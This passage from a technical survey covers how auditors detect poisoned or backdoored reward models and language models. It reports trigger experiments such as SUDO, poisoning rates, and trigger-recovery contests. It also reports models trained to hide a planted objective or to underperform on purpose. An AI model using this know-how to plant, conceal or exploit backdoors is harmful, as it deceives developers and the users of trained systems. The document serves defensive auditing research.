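The last row is odd, because a classifier that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. The random split is one possible cause. If the ordinary version of a pair was in the training set and the SUDO version was in the test set, a classifier that recognised the pair instead of the trigger would give the wrong label. The same problem could have lowered the other raw-activation scores, so the gap between 54.3% and 92.7% may exaggerate the advantage of sparse features. The gap was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,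 where the same kind of classifier scored 99.3% with sparse features and 88.7% with raw activations.

The classifier's accuracy shows that SUDO changes the sparse features. To test whether those changes cause the reversed rankings, the researchers found the 200 features whose average strength rose most when they added SUDO, then set those features almost to zero. They compared this with suppressing 200 random features and with subtracting SUDO's average effect from the raw activations.

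| Intervention | Flipped preferences restored | Ordinary preferences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the 200 selected features | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Suppress 200 random features | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Subtract SUDO's average effect from raw activations | 0.8% | 98.1% |

Suppressing random features changed about as many ordinary rankings as suppressing the selected ones, but repaired few of the reversed rankings. This suggests that the selected features, which are only about 1% of those in the autoencoder, carry much of the backdoor's effect. The small loss on ordinary pairs probably comes from replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which both interventions on sparse features do.

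Both percentages refer only to pairs that the model first ranked correctly. By construction, it started with 100% of the ordinary pairs right and 0% of the SUDO pairs. On the full Anthropic HH test set, its accuracy without SUDO was 73.9%. Losing 4.4% of those correct rankings would lower overall accuracy by about 3 points, unless the intervention also corrected some of the model's mistakes. The RewardBench 2 score fell slightly, from 41.8 to 41.3.

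Another correction, trained to adjust each response's score according to all its features, kept 97.7% of ordinary preferences on Anthropic HH but restored only 21.3% of the flipped ones. On TruthfulQA it restored 91.5% of the flipped preferences. Suppressing features, a simpler method, was more consistent for this backdoor and restored 95.5% on TruthfulQA.

### Why this is not yet a blind test

The researchers needed examples containing SUDO to train the classifier and to choose the 200 features. An auditor who has such examples already knows the trigger and can simply test it on ordinary prompts. The experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a trace in the activations, but not that someone could find that trace without knowing the trigger.

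A positive result from such a classifier isn't specific to poisoning either, because these classifiers identify inputs that disturb the model, whether or not anyone tampered with its training. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise paraphrases that reversed the rankings of three public reward models with no known poisoning. With sparse features, these classifiers were 92.1% to 94.9% accurate on Anthropic HH.

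Two further tests in the paper used variants the classifiers hadn't seen, but neither involved a new trigger. Both used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which has no known backdoor. In one test, the researchers appended unfamiliar warnings to the better responses and unfamiliar endorsements to the worse ones, and accuracy fell from 93.9% on the familiar phrases to 83.1% on the new ones. In the other, Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%.

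Some of what the classifiers learned therefore carries over to related manipulations, though the second drop is large. A closer test of blind detection would train the classifier on examples of one trigger and test it on an unrelated trigger in the same reward model. The paper leaves detection without such prior knowledge to future work.

### Ranking features without a trigger

SAFER, the method that Shi and colleagues used to choose which safety labels to flip, finds features by comparing preferred and rejected responses. Let P be a feature's total activation across all the preferred texts and R its total across the rejected ones. Each text consists of a prompt and a response, and the method counts activations only at the last token of each sentence. The feature's contrast score is

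contrast = (P − R) / (P + R + C)

where C is the average of P + R over all features. A feature with P = 300 and R = 100 has a contrast of 0.33 if C is 200.

GPT-4o then reads examples of the texts that activate the features with the largest contrasts, positive or negative, and rates each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Of the 16,384 features, Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating. To check the ratings, they had people score 500 random features. GPT-4o and the human raters gave identical scores for more than 80% of them, and their scores never differed by more than 2 points.

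The same ranking could in principle expose an attacker's target, but only under several conditions. First, the target must appear in the data, and more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. An auditor who has the poisoned training pairs from a brand attack may find the brand mostly in preferred responses. An auditor who has only the finished model could generate new pairs and use the suspect model to label the preferred response in each, but some of those pairs would have to mention the brand.

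The constant C lowers the contrast most for rare targets. If a brand feature is active only in preferred responses, R is 0 and the contrast is P / (P + C). When P equals C, the contrast is 0.5, close to the 0.59 of the top feature in the safety data. When P is a tenth of C, the contrast is only 0.09. C stops features with tiny totals from topping the list by chance, but it also hides rare features that an auditor would want to see.

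A trigger in the prompt is even harder to find. Both responses follow the same prompt, so a feature that responds only to SUDO adds equally to P and R, and its contrast is zero. An auditor would have to use data that includes SUDO and find features that respond to the combination of the word and a harmful response.

The autoencoder also needs features that represent the target. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that an autoencoder won't learn a backdoor feature unless its training data includes enough triggered examples. In a concept-detection test it cites, sparse autoencoders' F1 score (which reflects both missed detections and false alarms) fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the concept's share of the examples dropped from 50% to 1%.

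The SUDO experiment suggests that this requirement isn't absolute. The researchers trained their autoencoder on Anthropic HH, apparently without adding the trigger, and its features were enough to detect and largely suppress the backdoor. However, the effect was spread over features that the researchers could identify only by comparing texts with and without SUDO. An auditor reading the features one by one might not have found any labelled "SUDO".

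Finally, someone has to recognise the feature as suspicious. Filtering by GPT-4o's safety ratings would remove a feature for Coca-Cola from the list, because soft drinks have little to do with safety. An auditor who doesn't know the target would need to ask a broader question, such as whether the feature is a good reason to prefer a response. Many innocent features, such as those for formatting or polite openings, would also fail that test.

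Nadaf proposes ranking features by w · dᵢ but hasn't yet tested it. This method would not require preference pairs, since it uses only the weights of the reward model and the autoencoder. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) goes further and builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that every score comes from a small number of features. An auditor could then read each feature's weight directly, but only if the developer had designed the reward model this way.

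### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with neither a trigger nor a suspected behaviour. Their method needs a second model that the auditor believes to be clean, the anchor. It works as follows:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Train the anchor until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
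3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how far apart their activations still are.
4. Read the prompts with the largest mismatch.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the attacker's target, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. A large mismatch between the two on other prompts may therefore point to the target. The researchers tested 12 suspect language models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

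One suspect responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting Voldemort. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger this behaviour, but their mismatch as a group was still about six standard deviations above the average. This is promising for detecting poisoning that targets subjects such as brands and political causes, because an auditor might notice the subject without guessing the exact condition.

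Only two of the 12 suspects, Trojans 3 and 5, came from tampered preference data. They belong to a set of five poisoned Llama 2 7B policies that Rando, Croce and colleagues made for a public contest on finding backdoors (*Competition Report*, 2024). Each model complies with harmful requests when a secret string follows the prompt. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the preference data. They describe the training method as RLHF, but Haselhorst and colleagues describe it as DPO.

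For both trojans, requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making topped the ranking. This correctly indicated the kind of behaviour the attackers had changed, but it didn't reveal either secret string, because an arbitrary string has no related topics for the test prompts to cover. When the researchers supplied the triggers, the mismatch was about 65 and 95 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, so the method would have flagged them if the auditor had happened to try them.

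The result for harmful requests has another possible explanation. The anchor was the official chat version of Llama 2, which had learned to refuse such requests through separate training. Two clean models with different safety training might also disagree on these requests. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the mismatch too concentrated to be ordinary, but they acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell the two explanations apart.

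When the researchers audited two poisoned Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the method still ranked relevant prompts better than chance, but much less well than with a Qwen anchor. For one of the two models, no relevant group appeared in the top ten on their main measure. Like any reference model, the anchor also doesn't help if it has the same poisoning as the model being audited.

None of the suspects was a reward model. To adapt the method, an auditor would have to match activations on prompts and responses together, since an attacker's target may appear only in the response. The anchor should ideally be a clean reward model with the same base, because an ordinary language model would differ from the suspect in everything the suspect had learned about scoring.

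### Comparing a suspect with its base model

Many reward models start from a public language model, so an auditor can often subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference contains every change made in training, including any from poisoned data. But it consists of billions of numbers, and most of the changes are likely to be legitimate.

Zhong and Raghunathan reduce the difference to the directions in which training changed each layer's output most. They take the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 for a 32-layer model. They then run the model on ordinary text and record the usual range of its activations along each direction. The method flags a new prompt if its activations fall outside that range in any direction.

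Across all five contest policies, the method flagged between 98.7% and 100% of harmful prompts that contained the trigger, and falsely flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary prompts. A simpler comparison, based on the overall size of the activation difference, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4% of the harmful prompts with the trigger. This is strong evidence that poisoning through preference data can change a policy's weights in a distinctive way.

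However, as Zhong and Raghunathan state, their audit can't find a backdoor if none of the texts they examine contains the trigger. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to showing beforehand that it has no backdoor. For a reward model, monitoring could mean checking every prompt and response during policy training and setting aside the flagged ones before they affect the policy.

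Researchers have also adapted sparse autoencoders to compare two models. A crosscoder learns one list of features for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. A feature with almost no direction in the base model appears to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that some of these features are not new. Training the crosscoder to use few features can erase a direction that the base model uses, or make a shared concept look new because the base model represents it with a different combination of features.

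*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the approach to fine-tuning that changes only a narrow range of behaviour. On four tasks, it identified the changes from fine-tuning about as well as a method in which an AI agent repeatedly questions the model. Targeted poisoning is also a narrow change, but only relative to a clean reward model. A comparison with the base language model would show many new features unrelated to the attack, because the poisoned reward model has also learned to predict human preferences in general.

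Researchers have developed and tested these comparison methods on language models that write text, but apparently no one has published an attempt to use them on a poisoned reward model. The materials for a first attempt are public. They include the 7B reward model with the SUDO backdoor and an unpoisoned one that Rando and colleagues trained for their contest from the same base model and on the same Anthropic harmlessness data. A researcher could train a crosscoder on the pair and give the features that appear to be new in the poisoned model to someone who doesn't know the trigger.

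## Telling an implanted preference from an ordinary bias

A strong preference for something unrelated to quality does not prove that a reward model was attacked. Reward models with no known tampering also favour certain formats, tones and words, and some of these preferences are stronger than ones researchers have deliberately implanted.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested preference models on pairs of responses that differed only in one format feature, such as bold text, with 200 pairs per feature. Four of the six open models chose the bold version more than 95% of the time. The researchers then implanted the same preference in a reward model by taking training data without bold text and adding 0.7% of pairs in which a bold response beat a plain one. The resulting model chose bold in 88.0% of test pairs, up from 57.5% without the added pairs. An auditor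 using only these percentages would have suspected the four open models before the tampered one.

Newer reward models have similar faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led the RewardBench 2 table. All five scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer prefaced with an expression of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise got right, the model scored the user's answer higher between 24% and 63% of the time. The direction of a bias also varied between models. The oldest model favoured long solutions to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised length enough to score some short wrong solutions above long correct ones.

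Such preferences can greatly reduce accuracy. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split RewardBench pairs by five style features. The public model FsfairX got 95.1% of pairs right when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8% and 71.1%. For a smaller model, GRM, the length gap was less than one point. The researchers tried to remove the biases by setting the activations most correlated with each feature to typical values. When the better response was shorter, this raised FsfairX's accuracy only to 78.0%, while subtracting a length penalty raised it to 85.1%.

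### Harmless edits that reverse rankings

Ordinary reward models can also behave as if they had a trigger. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The changes range from typos and paraphrases to misleading code comments and jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules. The researchers tested ten models from the top of RewardBench in December 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven output scores, and three are language models that pick the better of two responses. The table shows some of the results.

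| Change | Largest fall in any model's accuracy | Models below chance (50%) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random Twitter handle added | 92% → 90% | 0 |
| Answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions swapped | 95% → 73% | 0 |
| "# bad" added to every line of both programs | 80% → 60% | 0 |
| "# bad" added to the correct program and "# good" to the faulty one | 96% → 10% | 8 |
| Better response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 87% → 44% | 1 |
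| Prompt written in a cipher that shifts each letter two places | 92% → 19% | 1 |
| Jailbreak prompt about an amoral chatbot | 91% → 8% | 2 |

SUDO reduced the accuracy of the 7B reward model with 10% poisoned data to 27%. The jailbreak prompt reversed one judge's rankings even more completely, but it hardly affected another judge built on a Llama model of the same size, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. An auditor could easily mistake such a difference for tampering.

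Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding the squared difference between the two scores to the training loss. On Chat pairs, the average fall in accuracy under the changes shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, partly because accuracy on the original pairs dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 78.3% to 82.6%. It also rose for Chat Hard and Reasoning, but fell from 75.3% to 73.1% for Safety. When the researchers used the new model to pick the best of 64 responses, or to choose training examples for a policy, an AI judge preferred the results to those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases.

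This kind of training probably wouldn't remove an implanted preference for a brand, because a paraphrase of a response that mentions Coca-Cola still mentions Coca-Cola.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier token rankings of ten public reward models from 3 prompts to 54, such as questions about the greatest thing ever. Models based on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models based on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher.

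To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Their experiments suggest that overcoming the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But two public reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. An auditor could search all those pairs without finding the source of the preference.

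### How many flagged models are poisoned

Suppose that 1 in 100 reward models is poisoned, and that a probe catches 90% of the poisoned ones but also flags 10% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 reward models, 100 are poisoned and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, or 8.3%, are poisoned. In general,

share of flagged models that are poisoned = p × c / [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

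where p is the share of all models that are poisoned, c the share of poisoned models the probe catches, and f the share of clean models it flags. Nobody knows the real value of p, and it probably differs between an established developer and an anonymous account on a public repository. The table keeps c at 90%.

| Share of models poisoned | Flagged models that are poisoned, if f = 10% | Flagged models that are poisoned, if f = 1% |
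|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Tests on collections with many poisoned models can hide this problem. In one round of TrojAI, a US government competition to find backdoors, about half of the image classifiers were poisoned. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models contained natural triggers, ordinary image features that worked much like planted ones. If a scanner caught 90% of the poisoned models and flagged 40% of the clean ones, about 69% of the models it flagged in that round would be poisoned. If only 1 in 100 models were poisoned, that share would fall to about 2%.

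Before the probe, the odds that a model is poisoned are 1 to 99. A flag is nine times as likely for a poisoned model as for a clean one, so it raises the odds to 1 to 11. To reach even odds, the auditor needs further evidence that is eleven times as common among flagged poisoned models as among flagged clean ones. Repeating the probe with new prompts won't provide this evidence, because the probe will again flag a clean model that favours bold text.

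### Signs of tampering and how they fail

There may be no sign that distinguishes an implanted preference from an ordinary bias in every attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. They built a backdoor into an image classifier by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". A tennis ball had a similar effect on a classifier trained on unaltered data.

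A narrow preference is more suspicious than a broad one. Bold text appears in so many responses that a reward model can easily learn to favour it by accident, but a preference for one soft drink over its rivals has fewer innocent explanations. Still, narrow preferences can arise without an attacker. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same task. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

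An implanted preference can also look broad. Wang and colleagues implanted a preference for length, and the reward models poisoned to favour praise of Coca-Cola also favoured praise of Pepsi.

Dependence on one exact string is probably stronger evidence of an implanted preference, particularly if the string is meaningless. In reWordBench, a random Twitter handle lowered accuracy by at most 2 points in any of the ten models, whereas SUDO reversed most of a poisoned model's rankings. The "# bad" comments and the jailbreak prompt also had large effects, but their meaning may explain those effects without poisoning. This evidence is weaker if the auditor found the string by searching for one that causes errors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, including some in language models. Testing for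 strings also misses attacks that target a topic or a group of users.

To reduce false alarms, Liu, Shen and colleagues treated a trigger as natural if its features were the same ones that normally distinguish the two kinds of image. This removed 78 to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased missed attacks by up to 30%. A similar check for reward models could test whether the favoured feature tends to accompany better responses in trusted data. An attacker could evade this check by choosing a feature that does, such as lists.

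The auditor can also look for the preference in sibling models, which are reward models with the same base but different preference data. If the siblings lack it, the suspect model's own training probably introduced it, but may have done so by accident. For example, OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to reduce several biases. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX chose the response with a list in 68.5% of pairs, and OffsetBias in 84%. The further training had apparently strengthened a preference its developers weren't tracking.

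Comparing a reward model with its siblings can also make an unusual preference look normal. Hahm and colleagues compared their reward model, which had learned to favour the word "AI", with four outside reward models. On matched pairs, the outside models more often scored the response without the word higher. But when the researchers used them to choose among the policy's responses, all four gave higher average scores to the ones with "AI", because that policy's better responses tended to contain the word. An auditor who compared only those averages would have concluded that all the models shared the preference.

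An auditor with access to the training pairs can check whether the favoured content appears mostly in preferred responses, but honest data contains lopsided patterns too. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text data, found that a type of apologetic refusal in RewardBench 2's safety pairs raised the odds of a response being preferred 161-fold. A cluster of odd pairs from a single contributor would be stronger evidence of an implanted preference, though that person might just have unusual taste.

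The pairs may also contain no visible trace of an attack. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how to give a policy a trait such as flattery by selecting existing preference pairs, without rewriting or relabelling any. The method scores each pair by how much more a language model favours the preferred response when instructed to be a flatterer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs strengthened the trait, including in different models. A search for repeated words could easily miss this. The paper's search method did recover instructions that reflected the hidden trait, so the pairs still contained usable evidence. These experiments used policies trained with DPO, not reward models.

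Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these signs occurs in clean and poisoned reward models. Until someone does, an auditor can use them to decide what to investigate, but not to calculate the probability of an attack.

### When intent matters

Intent may not matter at all in deciding whether to train a policy on a reward model, because the training algorithm uses the score regardless of where it came from. A 2-point bonus for bold text has the same effect whether an attacker or a careless annotator caused it. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on labels from four of their reward models, all four policies used more bold text and lists than before, including the one whose reward model had no biased pairs added to its training data.

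By this argument, many of the 990 clean models flagged in the example still deserve attention. If the probe measured the preference correctly, the reward model has a fault that training could amplify. The developer can't reject every model with such a fault, since all six open models Zhang and colleagues tested strongly favoured or penalised at least one format. It makes sense to weigh the harm each model's preferences would do against the effort of repairing them.

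Intent matters more when the developer decides whether to trust the supplier. In the example, accusing a supplier based on the probe alone would be wrong about 92% of the time. But if tampering is confirmed, the developer has reason to distrust the supplier's other models and datasets, and to find out who had access to them.

Whether a preference was implanted also affects where to look for further faults. If it arose by accident, related features are a good place to start. OpenAI found that its models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If an attacker implanted it, a second target need not resemble the first. That target may also be harder to find by chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone might exploit a natural weakness, while the backdoors it describes work only for people who know a secret key.

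Finally, intent affects how much evidence a developer should demand before accepting that a repair has worked. Even repairs to ordinary biases are hard to verify. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence that the repair had removed the bias without causing another problem. They recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two starting policies, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

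Once found, a planted fault can be easier to remove than a natural one. Liu, Shen and colleagues found this for image classifiers, where natural triggers often reflect a real resemblance between two classes. But removing one known trigger gives little evidence of whether the attacker planted others. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that defenders still can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean. If a developer has good evidence of tampering, retraining from an earlier, trusted model and dataset may therefore be safer than repairing the one fault they found.

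## Searching when the attacker's target is unknown

About 15 test pairs are enough to expose a fault as large as the one SUDO caused, if the auditor knows what to test. An auditor who doesn't know the target has to run the same kind of test on every candidate, so the amount of testing depends mainly on the number of candidates. That number is manageable for names but enormous for secret strings.

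### The size of the search

Suppose an auditor lists 100,000 companies, products, people and causes, and wants to know whether a suspect reward model misjudges responses that mention any of them. At the usual 5% significance level, so many tests would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Dividing that level by 100,000 keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 5.03. For a fault that lowers accuracy from 74% to 28%, the power formula used earlier then gives

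n = (5.03 + 0.84)² × (0.192 + 0.202) / 0.46² ≈ 64

pairs for each name. The suspect and a reference model must each score both responses in every pair, so the search takes 100,000 × 64 × 4 scorings, or about 26 million.

At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4.8 trillion operations to score a 300-token text. One GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second could finish the scoring in about three and a half days. Writing the pairs might cost more than scoring them. At the price Reber and colleagues paid for double rewriting, 6.4 million pairs would cost about $15,000.

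A two-stage search takes fewer scorings. The auditor could test every name on 25 pairs at the 5% level, then test the 5,000 or so names that stand out on 64 new pairs at a stricter level. This takes about 11 million scorings and raises the chance of finding the target from 80% to about 88%.

The table compares one-stage searches. They use the 46-point fault except where the table gives a 25-point fault, which is the size of the brand effect that Baumgärtner and colleagues measured on SHP.

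| What the auditor tries | Candidates | Pairs for each | Scorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 100,000 | 64 | 26 million |
| Names, with a 25-point fault | 100,000 | 175 | 70 million |
| Names in two tones and 20 kinds of prompt | 4 million | 80 | 1.3 billion |
| Five-token triggers from a 32,000-token vocabulary | 3 × 10²² | 230 | 3 × 10²⁵ |

A large developer could run even the third search, which would take roughly 180 GPU-days. The last would take nearly a million years at a trillion scorings a second, mainly because there are 32,000⁵ strings to try. The correction for multiple tests adds comparatively little, raising the number of pairs per candidate only from 64 to about 230.

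A trigger that is an ordinary word is much easier to find. A list of 100,000 words is as short as the list of names and might well include "sudo", a familiar computer command.

Searching for names has weaknesses that more computing power won't fix. The strict threshold protects against chance results but not against innocent differences between two reward models, so the auditor may get a long list of names that the models score differently for harmless reasons. The target may also be something that no list of names contains, such as a claim about vaccines or a style of argument.

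### Attempts to recover secret triggers

An auditor who can't try every string can still look for clues. Rando and colleagues tested how well this works in their 2024 contest on five poisoned Llama 2 policies. For each policy, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the policy's answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

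The organisers received 12 valid entries. The table shows the average scores without a trigger, with the planted trigger, and with the best string any team submitted.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | Best submitted string added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
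| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The winning team, TML, found a string that worked better than "ILoveAppleJuice" and shared no tokens with it.

Both entrants narrowed the search by comparing the five policies with one another. The five came from the same base model but had different triggers. The tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in that policy's training data, so their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, should change more than usual. For each policy, TML kept only the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most different in every comparison with the other four. For four of the policies, this left between 33 and 62 tokens, which reduced the number of possible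 five-token strings from 3 × 10²² to between 39 million and 916 million, few enough for a random search that changes one token at a time.

Mitka also used a hint from the organisers, who had announced that some triggers were readable English. For one policy, the tokens that stood out were "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed the missing pieces.

Auditors will rarely have these advantages. Rando and colleagues point out that in practice nobody is likely to have several matching models poisoned with different data. An auditor could instead compare the suspect model with its public base model, but ordinary preference training also changes embeddings. In the contest, all the policies had similar training, so much of that change would have cancelled out. The contestants knew that every policy had a trigger, where it went and what it did. Heavy poisoning had also made the backdoors strong.

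Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) later used the same five policies in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* to test ways to tell the planted triggers from the contestants' other harmful strings. They expected a planted trigger to survive small edits, such as a change of capitals, but to lose its effect when a phrase such as "Reply in English" followed it. They did not search for the triggers, because their search method looks for a fixed response to which the model gives an unusually high probability. These policies have no fixed response, since the trigger makes them comply with whatever the user asks.

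Finding a string that produces a malicious output is much easier than finding the attacker's actual trigger. In a 2023 contest on Pythia language models, contestants received the malicious outputs and had to reconstruct the triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run's strings produced those outputs with a 98.7% success rate. But their overlap with the real triggers scored only 0.167, while randomly chosen sentences scored about 0.14. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviews several earlier methods for reconstructing triggers and concludes that none had been shown to find the real ones.

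A string that reverses a reward model's rankings may likewise exploit a natural weakness, like those in reWordBench, instead of a planted trigger.

A language model may also reveal a trigger by repeating its training data. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on this and can be used without knowing the trigger or the target. It prompts a model to reproduce memorised examples, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. The method works mainly on fixed triggers.

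Searching for the target in text sampled from the model depends on the model repeating relevant text often enough. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from a language model they had trained to react to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Only one text was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor, although their activation-matching method ranked it second among the 512. Most reward models can't be scanned this way because their developers have replaced the layers that predict the next word.

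Access to a clean version of the model also helped in a challenge set by the trading firm Jane Street. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, and let contestants send prompts and read activations. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms*, one contestant reports making no progress with either method. Comparing the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 then pointed to tokens such as "O" and ".O" in one copy. Another AI model found that when a prompt contained only a grid of dots and Os, the copy ran Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. The contestant did not solve the other two copies.

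### Audits that begin without a hypothesis

Some audits look for any hidden behaviour, not just a trigger. Researchers have tested the audits below on language models that write text, not on reward models.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favor chocolate in recipes, and it tried to exploit these supposed preferences. Further training had taught it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Even tens of hours of work did not guarantee success.

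In a second game that year, Taylor and colleagues gave auditors five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and the other three were clean. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

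| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Free text continuations, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to responses, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering of activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

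Access to a model's internals helped less than these text-based tools, and its value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, the same tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points. They sometimes gave the agent false leads, and the agent could fail to interpret correct ones.

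The behaviour most like a targeted attack was excessive optimism only towards researchers from Anthropic. An agent limited to chat rarely found it, and none of the tools that use the models' internals helped. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, the models wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

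These success rates are generous because every model had something to find and wrong guesses were not penalized. But they may understate what a current agent could do, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025. A larger problem is that the best tools need the audited model to write text, and a reward model returns only a score. An auditor therefore has to supply the responses or get them from a policy, as with RewardExplainer.

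Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a fine-tuned language model and its base on the same ordinary text rather than questioning the model. They typically use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose likelihood fine-tuning increased most, then find which tokens appear most often across the lists.

They tried this on a public replication of the model from the 2025 game. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted beliefs. They included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", which featured in separate beliefs. Spanish and multilingual text also produced words for colours, which matched a belief about responses in Spanish. The choice of text therefore affects what an auditor can find.

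Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against the list of beliefs. An auditor without that list would see "calcium" and "copper" and have to guess that the belief concerned atomic numbers. The result is still good for a method that needs no prior suspicion and little computing power.

The method doesn't transfer directly to reward models. A language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position, including tokens that appear nowhere in the text. A reward model gives one number for a whole response, so the target would have to appear in the auditor's responses for the search to find it.

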